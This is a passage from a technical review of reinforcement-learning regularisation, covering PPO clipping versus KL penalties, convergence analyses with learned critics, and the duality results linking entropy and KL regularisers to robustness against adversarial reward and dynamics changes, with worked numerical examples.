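They also argue from the theory that PPO's adaptive KL penalty did worse than clipping because its weight changes abruptly, which breaks a continuity condition that a fixed weight satisfies. Later experiments by Colletti and Holzinger do not fit this explanation well, since the fixed penalty did even worse than the adaptive one on both Ant and the humanoid.

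Kuba and colleagues tested the theorem on three toy problems, the largest a five-by-five grid, with one run per algorithm. Every algorithm improved steadily and reached the best return, including those with no penalty. The results confirm the theorem where its assumptions hold, but the experiments did not test it with noisy values.

### Sensitivity to the strength of regularisation

Kleuker and colleagues carried out more than 500,000 training runs with neural networks and estimated values. They used MDPO (mirror descent policy optimisation) rather than PPO, and tested it in four small environments, including the cart-pole. For each pair of regularisers, they tried all 841 combinations of 29 values of α and 29 of λ, with five runs of each in every environment.

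With an entropy bonus and a KL drift penalty, the successful combinations formed an L shape on the grid. When λ was low, success depended mainly on α, and when α was low, it depended mainly on λ. The two regularisers could therefore partly replace each other, but training needed at least one. This is surprising because, in theory, an entropy bonus changes the best policy and a drift penalty does not. A likely reason is that both stop the policy from committing too early to actions that look good only because of estimation errors.

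Most combinations of α and λ worked poorly. Kleuker and colleagues measured insensitivity to these values with a robustness score, which averages the share of combinations that reached each performance level from 90 to 100 per cent of the maximum. The score was 7.5 per cent for entropy with KL, 0.01 per cent for the worst pair, and 14 per cent for the best, which combined entropy with an unusual divergence based on the probability of the most likely action. The score also depends on the range of values tested. Because λ ran from 0 to 50,000, many combinations were bound to be unsuitable.

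The right regularisation strength also depended on the task. When Kleuker and colleagues rescaled the cart-pole's rewards so that the maximum return ranged from 5 to 1,000, the smallest α and λ that allowed learning grew roughly in proportion to that maximum. This supports MPO's use of a KL limit instead of a penalty weight. Gradually reducing λ to zero during training made results clearly worse, which suggests that the drift penalty remains useful late in training.

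### What clipping does to individual samples

Colletti and Holzinger reproduce clipping with a KL-style penalty. The penalty adds its coefficient, divided by the probability ratio w, to the sample's advantage A. Wherever the clipped objective is flat, the coefficient is −w × A, so the penalty cancels the advantage. For example, with a ratio of 1.5 and an advantage of +1, the coefficient is −1.5 and the penalty adds −1.

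"Penalty" is a loose term here, because the coefficient is negative whenever the advantage is positive, whereas an ordinary KL penalty has a positive coefficient. In Colletti and Holzinger's experiments, clipping and this penalty gave identical average returns on all seven tasks, as they should if the algebra is right.

The formula suggests that a single penalty weight can fail on hard tasks because a weight large enough to restrain the few samples with extreme ratios also holds back all the others. Clipping acts only on samples whose ratios have left the range. It may also make results more consistent. On the half-cheetah, clipping and the two ordinary penalties had similar average returns, but the standard deviation between runs was 312 with clipping and over 1,000 with either penalty. This is weak evidence because each method had only five runs, and there was no such difference on the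 walker.

Karpel and colleagues studied samples that move the wrong way, such as a good action that becomes less likely. Across seven simulated robot tasks, PPO moved the probability ratio in the wrong direction for about 40 per cent of samples with positive advantages and 35 per cent of those with negative ones. They attribute this to random sampling, noisy advantage estimates and small minibatches. Some of these moves may be correct, because "wrong" here means contrary to the estimated advantage, and that estimate can be inaccurate.

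Their algorithm makes the objective steeper once a ratio has moved far enough in the wrong direction. They prove that, from such a point, one small enough gradient step brings the ratio closer to 1 than a PPO step would, if the gradients of the affected samples broadly agree. The proof does not cover a whole update or the return.

In the experiments, the share of samples far in the wrong direction fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per cent for negative advantages and from 6.9 to 4.3 per cent for positive ones. Final returns rose by 38 per cent on the hopper and by 26 per cent on both the swimmer and the humanoid. Returns on the other four tasks changed by less than 3 per cent, falling slightly on Ant.

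The rise in the hopper return from 938 to 1,297 looks less impressive next to Colletti and Holzinger's experiments, where ordinary PPO reached 2,598 on the same task. Other settings can matter more than the objective, as Engstrom and colleagues found. When Karpel and colleagues applied the steeper slope to smaller deviations, fewer samples moved the wrong way, but returns were lower.

### Convergence with a learned value network

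Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, drop the assumption of exact values. They analyse PPO as it learns a policy and a value network together and reuses each batch for several updates. The difficulty is that errors in the predicted values skew the policy updates, and each policy update changes the values that the value network should predict.

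They prove that the average squared gradient of the return and the average error of the value network both shrink at least as fast as T^(−2/5), where T is the number of updates, if the learning rates, batch size and KL limit follow suitable schedules. Halving this bound takes about 5.7 times as many updates. A small gradient means that no small change to the policy network would improve the return much, but a much better policy may still exist. The theorem also does not guarantee that every update improves the return. Its conclusion, which allows for learned values, is therefore considerably weaker than that of mirror learning.

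The proof still depends on demanding assumptions. The value network must be able to represent the true values, and the policy must give every relevant action at least some minimum probability. The average KL divergence from the policy that collected the batch must stay below a limit κ throughout the update. The proof therefore assumes the limit on policy change that Schulman and colleagues hoped clipping would provide. PPO software often approximates such a limit by ending an update early when the measured divergence grows too large. Su and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover unrestricted PPO with neural networks.

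One term in the bound measures the distortion from clipping and is proportional to κ(1 + 1/ε)², where ε is the clipping range. For a fixed κ, narrowing the range from 0.2 to 0.1 raises this term from 36κ to 121κ. A narrower range is therefore not automatically safer, although the actual distortion may be much smaller than the bound. In a small test on an eight-step task, errors in the value network changed which samples PPO clipped. The resulting distortion was about five times as large when the value network learned slowly as when it learned fast.

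### Stable training and changed environments

These studies support the fairly general conclusion that training with noisy estimates and many gradient steps per batch needs something to stop the policy from changing too fast. Clipping does this well with little tuning, but a KL limit can also do it, and on some tasks a low learning rate or an entropy bonus can too.

The same theory suggests that a drift regulariser has little effect on how well the finished policy copes with change. If only one policy is optimal for the nominal pole, then under the assumptions of mirror learning, TRPO, PPO and greedy policy iteration all converge to it, even if it does badly on a longer pole. If several policies are equally good on the nominal pole, the drift regulariser can affect which of them training finds, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a more robust one.

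Real training has estimation errors and usually stops before it converges, so a drift regulariser could still affect the final policy. But all the returns in these studies come from the training environment, so they can't show whether this effect makes the policy more or less robust. The partial substitution that Kleuker and colleagues found may not carry over to changed environments, because only the entropy bonus still rewards randomness when training ends. A policy trained with a drift regulariser and one trained with an entropy bonus could earn the same return on the training pole but very different returns on a longer one.

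The code-level findings also make the earlier tests in changed environments harder to interpret. Packer and colleagues compared complete implementations of PPO and A2C, and Zhao and colleagues did the same for PPO, TRPO and DDPG. If implementation details such as reward scaling can account for most of PPO's lead over TRPO in the training environment, they could also account for part of the differences between algorithms when the masses or lengths change.

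## Regularised policies and changed rewards: the duality results, 2014–2022

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties towards a fixed policy still affect the policy when training converges, unlike drift penalties. Papers published between 2014 and 2022 proved that these regularisers protect against certain changes in the rewards. Maximising reward minus a convex penalty is equivalent to maximising reward against an adversary who alters the reward function, and the choice of penalty determines which changes the adversary can make.

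### From a penalty to an adversary

The proofs rest on the convex conjugate. For a function f, it is

f*(y) = max over x of [ xy − f(x) ].

Suppose a workshop can make x chairs at a total cost of f(x) and sell each for a price y. Then f*(y) is the largest profit possible at that price. If f(x) = x² and the price is 6, the workshop earns the most by making 3 chairs, which bring in 18 and cost 9, for a profit of 9. For this cost function, f*(y) = y²/4 at any price y.

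For a convex function without jumps, applying the same operation to f* gives back f:

f(x) = max over y of [ xy − f*(y) ].

With x = 3, a price of 6 gives 18 − 9 = 9, which is the cost of 3 chairs, and any other price gives less. Each price defines a straight line in x, and the curve f is the upper edge of all these lines. A convex penalty therefore equals, at each point, the largest value among a family of linear functions.

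Now take a single decision, with a convex penalty Ω(π) on the action probabilities. In place of a price there is a number Δr(a) for each action, and the penalty is the maximum over Δr of Σ π(a) Δr(a) − Ω*(Δr). Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding the minimum of the negatives, so

Σ π(a) r(a) − Ω(π) = min over Δr of [ Σ π(a) ( r(a) − Δr(a) ) + Ω*(Δr) ].

The left side is the regularised objective. On the right, an adversary subtracts Δr(a) from each action's reward but must add Ω*(Δr) to the total. A negative Δr(a) raises the action's reward. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the policy with the best regularised objective is also the best against this adversary.

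The same argument works for a task with many steps. The return is linear in the rewards as long as the dynamics stay the same, so the policy's visit frequencies can replace the action probabilities.

### The adversary behind a KL penalty

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the adversary's limits for several penalties. The KL penalty is (1/β) KL(π‖π₀), where π₀ is a fixed reference policy. A larger β means a weaker penalty here, whereas in PPO's KL penalty β is the weight itself. The adversary's best choice is

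Δr(a) = (1/β) ln( π(a)/π₀(a) ).

It lowers the reward of actions that the policy takes more often than the reference does, and raises the reward of the others. At this choice the adversary's payment is zero, which makes it possible to replace the payment with a limit in each state:

Σ π₀(a) e^(βΔr(a)) ≤ 1.

A short calculation shows why the limit works. The policy's average loss, minus the KL penalty, is

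Σ π(a) Δr(a) − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀) = (1/β) Σ π(a) ln( π₀(a) e^(βΔr(a)) / π(a) ).

An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. For any permitted change of rewards, the logarithm of the average here is at most ln Σ π₀(a) e^(βΔr(a)), which is zero or less. The average loss is therefore never larger than the penalty, so the policy's average reward is at least the value of its regularised objective.

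Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that have rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. With β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses each action with equal probability, the best regularised policy has probabilities 0.574 and 0.426. It earns 0.972 on average, and subtracting the regularisation penalty of 0.011 leaves 0.961. The adversary takes 0.139 off the first reward and adds 0.161 to the second, so both rewards become 0.961.

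Other policies have a lower worst case under the same limit:

| Policy | Average original reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 1.100 | 0.407 |
| First action 57.4% of the time | 0.972 | 0.961 |
| Fair coin | 0.950 | 0.950 |

Against the policy that always takes the first action, the adversary can cut that action's reward by almost ln 2 (0.693) if it raises the second action's reward enough. The policy never takes the second action, so it doesn't benefit from the increase. Compared with this policy, the regularised policy earns 0.128 less under the original reward but 0.554 more in the worst case. Randomising between the actions helps because the adversary must raise one action's reward more to cut the other's further, and the regularised policy sometimes collects the higher reward.

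The calculation holds for any policy, however it was trained. Even the policy that always takes the first action has a guaranteed return of 0.407. Training with the penalty finds the policy with the highest guaranteed return.

The strength of the penalty makes a large difference:

| β | Probability of first action | Average original reward | Guaranteed reward | Limit on a cut in either reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
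| 0.1 | 0.507 | 0.952 | 0.951 | 6.93 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.972 | 0.961 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 1.086 | 1.036 | 0.07 |

With a weak penalty, the policy gets more of the original reward but is protected only against small cuts in reward. PPO's entropy bonus has a weight of 0.01 on Atari, which corresponds to β = 100. In a one-step problem with two actions, the guarantee would then cover no cut larger than 0.007. For tasks with more than one step, the theorem covers the entropy term of MaxEnt RL but not PPO's entropy bonus.

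### From one decision to whole tasks

The first of these results came from work on bounded rationality, the study of decisions under limited time or computation. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, considered a decision-maker who starts with a default policy and is penalised for moving away from it, as measured by KL divergence. They showed that this is equivalent to a game in which an imaginary adversary subtracts an amount from each payoff and receives a penalty exponential in that amount. Their formula for the adversary's choice differs from the one above only by a constant, because they scale the penalty differently. They also proved that the adversary's best strategy leaves every action with the same net payoff, as in the example, where both altered rewards are 0.961. Game theorists call this indifference, and it is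 typical of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

Ortega and Lee analysed a single decision. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) extended their analysis to MaxEnt RL and showed that it is equivalent to a game in which an adversary chooses the reward function.

They also studied uncertainty about rewards in which the goal is hidden and the program tries again until it succeeds. For example, a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.9 and in the right jar with probability 0.1. A policy that always opens the left jar will never find the cookie if it is in the right one. A policy that picks the correct jar with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, and the best policy chooses each jar in proportion to the square root of the probability that it holds the cookie. In this example, the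 best policy opens the left jar 75 per cent of the time and needs 1.6 attempts on average. Opening the left jar 50 or 90 per cent of the time takes 2 attempts on average. MaxEnt RL finds the best policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of its probability. However, the policy needs randomness only because it cannot remember its earlier attempts. With a memory, it could open the left jar first and the right jar second, which takes 1.1 attempts on average.

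Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extended the result well beyond entropy. Their objective can be any concave function of the policy's visit frequencies, subject to a mild continuity condition. This includes reward minus any convex penalty, and also imitation learning, where the program tries to match the visit frequencies of an expert. They proved that the highest value of the objective equals

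min over r′ of [ best return under r′ + price of r′ ],

where r′ is the altered reward function and the price comes from the convex conjugate. For soft actor-critic, a widely used MaxEnt RL algorithm, the price depends on the state with the most severe cuts and rises exponentially. With an entropy weight of 1, cutting the rewards of all actions in one state by 1 costs the adversary 1.72, while cutting them by 3 costs 19.1.

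Husain and colleagues also proved that the regularised policy is optimal for the adversary's reward function, but this result is weaker than it sounds. In the two-action example, both altered rewards are 0.961, so every policy is optimal, including the one that always takes the originally worse action. The regularised policy stands out only when policies are compared across all the rewards the adversary could have chosen.

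Brekelmans and colleagues showed that the same result holds in longer tasks. For the best policy under a KL penalty, the adversary reduces the reward for each action by that action's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), calculated with the penalty included. Every action in a state then has the same value, so all policies earn the same return under the adversary's rewards.

They illustrated this in a small grid world, where the program gets 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 whenever it steps in water. In the square to the left of the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving right and raises the rewards for moving up or down, towards the water. A strong penalty lets the policy withstand large changes but lowers its regularised return, while a weak penalty leaves the policy nearly deterministic and able to withstand only small changes. The experiment shows how the formulas work in a longer task,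 but it does not test the policies on an independently chosen new task.

Their analysis also covers the α-divergences, a family of measures that includes KL divergence. Here α selects the measure and is not the weight of a regulariser. For some of these penalties, the best policy is deterministic. With α = 2 and β = 10, the best policy in the two-action example always takes the first action, and the adversary can reduce the policy's average reward only from 1.1 to 1.05. A deterministic policy can therefore be somewhat robust to reward changes if the uncertainty set is small enough.

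### Starting from the uncertainty set

Someone who needs a robust policy usually begins with the changes that seem plausible. Derman and colleagues therefore worked in the opposite direction, from an uncertainty set to the penalty that protects against it. Their Theorem 3.1 assumes known dynamics and lets the adversary add a vector of changes c to the rewards in each state s, chosen from a set U_s. The matching penalty is the policy's largest possible average loss in that state:

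Ω(π) = max over c in U_s of [ −Σ π(a) c(a) ].

The worst-case average reward in a state is the nominal average minus this loss. The dynamics are fixed and the adversary can choose the reward changes in each state separately, so it can inflict the largest loss in every state at once. The robust problem is therefore a regularised MDP, and the program can learn the robust policy using only data from the nominal environment.

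If U_s contains all reward changes of Euclidean length at most ρ, the penalty is ρ times the length of the policy vector, √(Σ π(a)²). With rewards of 1.1 and 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the best policy takes the first action 73 per cent of the time and has a worst-case expected reward of 0.630. Always taking the first action gives 0.600, and choosing each action half the time gives 0.596. If ρ is 0.3 or less, always taking the first action is best, because the possible changes are too small compared with the difference between the actions' rewards for randomising to help.

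Derman and colleagues also looked for sets of rewards that correspond to the usual regularisers. For an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, they found a set in which the reward of each action rises by at least ln(1/π(a)). For a KL penalty, the smallest permitted change is ln(π₀(a)/π(a)), which can be negative. In the example with β = 1, the KL set contains every pair of rewards that are both at least 0.961, so it excludes the original pair, which has a reward of 0.8. The set that Brekelmans and colleagues derived from the same penalty is larger and includes the original pair.

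These intervals let the adversary choose the reward of each action separately. Under sa-rectangularity, where the adversary can also do this, some deterministic policy is among the best, but an entropy bonus produces a random policy. Derman and colleagues explain that the difference arises because the intervals depend on the policy. When the policy takes an action less often, the smallest reward that the adversary may give that action goes up.

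### MaxEnt RL and its own training reward

In 2021, Eysenbach and Levine proved a reward theorem for MaxEnt RL as a step towards a theorem about dynamics. With an entropy weight of 1, the adversary may pick any rewards for which ln Σ e^(Δr(a)), summed over the steps of an episode and averaged over the policy's behaviour, is at most ε. The policy's worst-case return is then its ordinary return plus its entropy, minus ε. The theorem is stated without the ε, so it is exact only if ε = 0, but this doesn't affect the choice of policy as long as ε is the same for all policies.

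In their two-action example, the rewards are 2 and 1. The MaxEnt policy takes the first action with probability 0.731, earns 1.731 on average and has an entropy of 0.582. With ε = 0, its worst-case average reward is therefore 2.313. But no policy can earn more than 2 on average with the original rewards, so those rewards cannot be in the uncertainty set. The adversary raises both rewards to 2.313.

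Eysenbach and Levine write that MaxEnt RL is not robust with respect to the reward function it trains on. They are discussing their dynamics theorem, where the guarantee is for one reward function and the training uses another. But Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the plots of the reward theorem suggest the same conclusion. An appendix to the 2021 paper also gives the surprising result that a larger entropy weight shrinks the uncertainty set, which makes the policy look less robust.

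Brekelmans and colleagues resolve both puzzles by replacing entropy with KL divergence from a policy that picks all n actions equally often. The two objectives differ only by the constant ln n, so they have the same best policy. The guarantee changes because it compares the policy's return with the value of the objective. In the example, the entropy version guarantees a return of 2.313 over a small set of rewards. For the same policy, the KL version guarantees 2.313 − ln 2 = 1.620 over a larger set. This set includes the original rewards, under which the policy earns 1.731.

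The constant also explains the effect of the entropy weight. If the adversary changes both rewards by the same amount in the entropy version with weight α, both have to rise by at least α ln 2, which is 0.69 for α = 1 and 1.39 for α = 2. A larger weight therefore rules out more reward functions. In the KL version, an equal change cannot be negative, whatever the weight. A larger weight lets the adversary cut one reward further if it raises the other, so the set of allowed reward functions grows, as one would expect of stronger regularisation.

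MaxEnt RL is therefore robust to rewards close to its training reward, and a larger entropy weight makes it more robust. But Eysenbach and Levine note that more robustness is not always better, because a policy that has to be robust to everything may have to do nothing.

The reward theorem was tested on four simulated robot tasks, with five runs of each method. MaxEnt RL and a standard algorithm both earned high returns on the original rewards, but only MaxEnt RL did well on the worst-case rewards, r(s,a) − ln π(a|s). This is weak evidence of robustness in practice because those rewards, averaged over the policy's actions, equal the original reward plus entropy, which is essentially what MaxEnt RL maximises in training. The test confirms that the algorithm optimises its objective, but not that the reward changes the theorem covers resemble ones that people would meet.

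Another of their experiments used randomly drawn reward functions rather than ones produced by MaxEnt RL. Each problem had five actions and five reward functions, and the aim was a high return on the worst of the five. Eysenbach and Levine searched for a more pessimistic reward function whose uncertainty set contained all five, then applied MaxEnt RL to it. Averaged over ten problems, this method achieved 91 per cent of the best possible worst-case return. A policy that chose uniformly at random achieved 60 per cent, and a policy that maximised the lowest of each action's five rewards achieved 56 per cent. MaxEnt RL can therefore protect against a chosen set of reward functions, but the training reward has to be designed for that set.

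### Which reward changes the guarantee covers

Under the KL limit, the adversary cannot lower the reward of one action without raising the reward of another in the same state. This excludes many ordinary changes, such as a new scoring rule for the cart-pole that takes 0.1 off the reward for every step on which the cart is away from the middle of the track, whichever way the program pushes. In those states Σ π₀(a) e^(βΔr(a)) is e^(0.1β), which is greater than 1 however strong the penalty, so the change is outside the uncertainty set. Averaging the limit over the visited states, as in the 2021 theorem, doesn't help, because the new rule raises no reward anywhere. The regularised policy might still cope well with the new rule, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

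Several of these uncertainty sets also depend on the policy, whereas a standard robust MDP uses the same set for all policies. The intervals that Derman and colleagues derived for entropy and KL penalties change with the action probabilities. In the 2021 theorem, the limit is an average over the states that the policy visits, so the adversary can make larger changes in some states than in others. The KL limit avoids this dependence if it applies to each state separately, because it contains π₀ and β but not π, although the worst-case rewards still depend on the policy.

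The guarantee also applies only to a policy that acts with its trained probabilities. Eysenbach and Levine observed in 2019 that many researchers train a random policy with MaxEnt RL and then evaluate a deterministic version of it. In the example with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, always taking the more probable action reduces the guaranteed reward from 0.961 to 0.407. If the deterministic version copes well with a change, the reward theorem for the random policy does not explain why.

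When developers use PPO to train a language model on a reward model learned from human preferences, they often add a KL penalty towards a fixed reference, which is a copy of the language model from before this training. Brekelmans and colleagues say that reward robustness is particularly relevant to learning from human preferences because the learned reward is uncertain. If each whole response is treated as one action and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, then β = 10. A trained model with a KL divergence of 20 from the reference then has an average true reward at most 2 below its average learned reward, provided the reward model's errors are within the theorem's limit. This limit is strict. If the reward model overrates one in a hundred of the reference model's responses by 1 point, those responses alone contribute 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 220, to a sum that may not exceed 1. The KL penalty may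 still reduce the harm from such a flaw by keeping the model close to the reference, but the theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

### When the reference policy moves

In TRPO, PPO with clipping and MPO, the reference policy changes during training. The calculations from here on apply the formulas above to that case and are not results from the papers.

Suppose each update maximises the average reward minus λ KL(π‖π_old), which is the KL penalty with β = 1/λ and π₀ = π_old. After any single update, the new policy has a guarantee with the previous policy as its reference. At convergence π = π_old, so the adversary's best choice is

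Δr(a) = λ ln( π(a)/π(a) ) = 0.

The guarantee is now that the policy earns at least its original return under any change that satisfies Σ π(a) e^(Δr(a)/λ) ≤ 1. This guarantee is trivial, because every such change leaves the policy's average reward the same or raises it.

For example, if the converged policy always takes the action with reward 1.1, the limit prevents the adversary from lowering that reward, whatever the value of λ. The adversary can change the other reward freely, but the policy never takes that action.

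Other drift regularisers lead to the same result. In the convex case, the adversary's best choice is the slope of the penalty at the current policy. Mirror learning requires this slope to be zero where the policy does not change, so reversing the KL divergence or clipping the ratios does not restore the guarantee.

### Stopping before convergence

If training stops early, the policy still bears traces of its starting point. Take a one-step problem with fixed rewards and a drift penalty of strength λ. As in the pole example, each update multiplies the old probabilities by the same factors, here e^(r/λ), and rescales them. After K updates,

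π_K(a) ∝ π₀(a) e^(K r(a)/λ).

This is exactly the best policy under a single KL penalty of weight λ/K (β = K/λ) towards the fixed starting policy π₀, even though the penalty at each update was towards a moving reference.

With λ = 10, rewards of 2 and 1, and a fair coin as the starting policy, the results after 10 and 100 updates are:

| Updates | β | Probability of better action | Average original reward | Guaranteed reward | Limit on a cut in either reward |
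|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.731 | 1.731 | 1.620 | 0.693 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.99995 | 2.000 | 1.931 | 0.069 |

The guaranteed reward is higher after 100 updates than after 10, but the largest cut it covers is ten times smaller. Under the wider limit that applies after 10 updates, the policy from 100 updates has a worst case of only 1.307, compared with 1.620 for the policy from 10 updates.

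This protection may disappear quickly in practice. In the earlier MPO example, with action values of 1 and 0, the probability of the better action exceeded 0.999 after three rounds. That corresponds to a β above 6.9, so the adversary could cut either reward by at most about 0.1.

The guarantee also does not depend on the drift penalty. Ordinary gradient ascent that starts from the same random policy and stops when the probability of the better action reaches 0.731 produces the same policy, with the same worst case. The penalty matters here only because it slows training, so the policy is still close to its random start after a given number of updates.

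The equivalence is not exact in longer tasks. The action values change as the policy improves, so the exponent becomes a sum of the values from all the earlier updates. The resulting policy is generally not the best one for any single KL penalty. The inequality for an arbitrary policy still holds with π₀ as the reference, but training no longer maximises the guaranteed return.

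## Regularised policies and changed dynamics: the theorems of 2021

An entropy bonus or a KL penalty towards a fixed policy guarantees a minimum return under certain changes to the rewards. Changes to the dynamics are harder to cover, because they also alter which states the policy visits. In 2021, Eysenbach and Levine looked for the changes in dynamics that an existing regulariser, the entropy term of MaxEnt RL, protects against. Derman and colleagues, in the same year, started from a set of possible dynamics and looked for the regulariser that matches it.

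### A lower bound for MaxEnt RL

Eysenbach and Levine's theorem concerns episodes of T steps without discounting, and all rewards must be positive. To protect the return for a reward function r, the program runs MaxEnt RL on a different, pessimistic reward:

r̄(s,a) = (1/T) ln r(s,a) + H(s′|s,a).

The last term is the entropy of the next state. It is high where the outcome of an action is already uncertain, and it can be left out of the program if the noise is the same everywhere.

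Let J(π) be the policy's total pessimistic reward plus its entropy, in the nominal environment and with an entropy weight of 1. The theorem states that

min over P̃ in U(π) of [ return plus entropy under P̃ ] ≥ T e^J(π).

The uncertainty set U(π) contains all dynamics P̃ for which

average of Σ ln [ ΣΣ P(s′|s,a) / P̃(s′|s,a) ] ≤ ε.

The outer sum runs over the steps of an episode, the inner sums run over all actions and next states, and the average is over the policy's behaviour in the nominal environment. The ratio is large when the new dynamics make a likely outcome rare. As in the reward theorem, the limit applies only on average, so the adversary can concentrate its changes in a few states.

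The pessimistic reward can lead to a very random policy. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and in one of them the policy chooses between rewards of 100 and 1, with no effect on later steps. The larger reward adds only ln(100)/100, or 0.046, to J, while choosing by a fair coin toss adds 0.69 through entropy. The best policy for J takes the larger reward only 51 per cent of the time. If the choice fixed the reward for all 100 steps, the larger reward would add 4.6, and the best policy would take it 99 per cent of the time.

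### From changed dynamics to changed rewards

The proof turns a change of dynamics into a change of reward, which the earlier theorem can handle.

1. The return under P̃ equals an average over trajectories from the nominal environment, if each trajectory's return is multiplied by the product of P̃/P over its steps.
2. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The logarithm of the return under P̃ is therefore at least the nominal average of ln(return) minus the sum of ln(P/P̃).
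3. By the same inequality, ln(return) is at least ln T plus the sum of (1/T) ln r over the steps.
4. The new dynamics thus act like a deduction of Δ = ln(P/P̃) from the reward at each step. For example, an outcome that becomes half as likely carries a deduction of ln 2, or 0.69.
5. The limit on the adversary restricts the sum of e^Δ over actions and next states, just as the limit in the reward theorem restricts a sum over actions. The same duality shows that the total deduction is at most ε minus the entropy of the action and next state together. That entropy is the policy's entropy plus the next-state entropy in r̄.

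These steps prove a slightly different bound from the one in the theorem:

min over P̃ in U(π) of [ return under P̃ ] ≥ T e^(J(π) − ε).

As in the reward theorem, the published statement leaves out ε. The omission matters in a one-step task with two actions, each with a reward of 1, and only one possible next state. The return is always 1, and choosing each action with equal probability adds 0.69 in entropy, for a total of 1.69. The published bound is e^(ln 2), or 2, which is too high because the return is only 1. The smallest ε that admits the only possible dynamics is ln 2, and with this value the corrected bound is 1.

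The corrected bound also shows how randomness enlarges the set. If the policy's entropy rises by 1 and its pessimistic reward stays the same, ε can rise by 1 without lowering the guaranteed return. For tasks with a finite number of actions, Eysenbach and Levine prove a related result in which ε is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode. They conclude that a larger entropy weight protects against more changes.

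### Which dynamics the set contains

In an invented example, every state has two actions, each of which succeeds with probability 0.9 and slips with probability 0.1. The inner sum for the nominal dynamics is 4, because each of the four ratios is 1. Suppose the limit is just large enough to admit the nominal dynamics, so that the sum may not exceed 4 in any state. If the adversary changes both actions alike, it can choose any slip probability from 0.1 to 0.5. The nominal environment is therefore at the edge of this set, because its slip probability is the lowest allowed.

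If a policy always takes the first action, the adversary can use less of its budget on the second action and raise the first action's slip probability to 0.60. The average slip probability can't exceed 0.5 if the policy chooses each action with equal probability. Randomness helps, as it does with changed rewards, because the adversary has one budget for both actions.

The guaranteed return in this example is very low. If every step earns 1 and an episode has ten steps, the corrected bound guarantees a return of 0.25 for the coin-tossing policy and 0.00025 for the policy that always takes the first action. Both policies actually earn 10, because the reward doesn't depend on the state. The bound shrinks by a constant factor with each step, so for an episode of 100 steps it is practically zero. It may still rank policies usefully, but it is little help in predicting how much return a policy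 will keep.

In Eysenbach and Levine's example, the state and the action are each a single number between −10 and 10. The next state is a linear function of both, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary shifts the next state by β and raises the standard deviation to √2. This uses ½β² + c of the budget at each step, where c is a constant that depends on the range of actions and the added noise. A budget of c + 0.5 per step therefore allows a shift of 1, and c + 2 allows a shift of 2.

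In a blog post about the paper, Eysenbach describes this set as all changes that move the expected next state by less than ε. But according to the paper's appendix, the adversary must also add noise, because the budget it needs becomes infinite if the standard deviation stays at 1. A wind that pushes the robot by the same amount at every step, without making its motion more random, is therefore outside the set in this example.

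### Tests on simulated robots

Eysenbach and Levine tested MaxEnt RL with soft actor-critic. According to the main text, the standard algorithm in the obstacle and button tests was TD3, which learns a deterministic policy. According to the appendix, however, the standard results came from the same soft actor-critic code with an entropy weight close to zero. The comparison isolates the entropy term well if the appendix is right, but other differences between the algorithms could have contributed to the results if the main text is. None of the dynamics tests used PPO, TRPO or MPO.

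In the obstacle test, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal on an empty table. Eysenbach and Levine then put three blocks, each 3 centimetres wide, across the direct path and ran 100 episodes. The standard RL policy (entropy weight 0.00001) always took the same route and almost always hit the blocks. The MaxEnt RL policy (entropy weight 0.01) had learned many routes and often went around them.

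In a second test on the same task, Eysenbach and Levine pushed the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. They varied the size of the push and trained policies with several entropy weights. All the policies did well without a push, but only the one with the largest weight withstood the larger pushes. This is good evidence that the entropy term itself makes the difference, because the algorithm and the task stayed the same.

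In the third test, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole. For each policy, a search algorithm looked for the hole position that caused the most failures, so the test measured worst-case performance. In the blog post, Eysenbach reports that both policies always succeeded when the hole moved by at most 1 centimetre. With shifts of up to 2 centimetres, the MaxEnt policy succeeded in 95 per cent of trials and the standard policy almost never did, and both failed beyond 2 centimetres.

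The fourth test compared MaxEnt RL with two methods designed for robustness, PR-MDP and NR-MDP, which train a policy against an adversary. After training, Eysenbach and Levine changed the masses of simulated robots, including the half-cheetah, the hopper and the walker, and averaged returns over 30 episodes for each of five seeds. MaxEnt RL with a large entropy weight did about as well as both or better.

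The two robust methods build on DDPG, which is older than soft actor-critic, so Eysenbach and Levine checked whether this explained the result. They gave the robust methods larger networks, a second value network or more exploration noise. These changes helped little, except that PR-MDP with a larger network became the best method on the hopper for large masses.

Another test, in which a robot pressed a button, is weaker evidence about dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine made the button appear to move by altering the robot's observations, so the test measured robustness to a false reading of the button's position.

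The results support the claim that MaxEnt RL can help with changed dynamics, but the experiments don't test the theorem closely. The descriptions of the tests mention no pessimistic reward, and the changes were not chosen from the theorem's uncertainty set. The theorem also doesn't predict how much return a policy should keep. Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness appears only with relatively large entropy weights. Whether a weight is large depends on the scale of the rewards, and they used 0.01 in the puck test and 10 in the button test. PPO's weight of 0.01 on Atari is therefore not comparable with the same weight in the puck test.

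### Sampled and averaged actions

Like the reward guarantee, the bound for a MaxEnt policy holds only if the policy samples its actions after training, instead of always taking the average or most probable one.

In the obstacle test, the policy seems to have sampled its actions, since Eysenbach and Levine contrast the "stochastic policy" of MaxEnt RL with the deterministic one, and the MaxEnt policy took different routes from the same starting position. They do not say whether it also sampled its actions in the other tests, including the one with changed masses.

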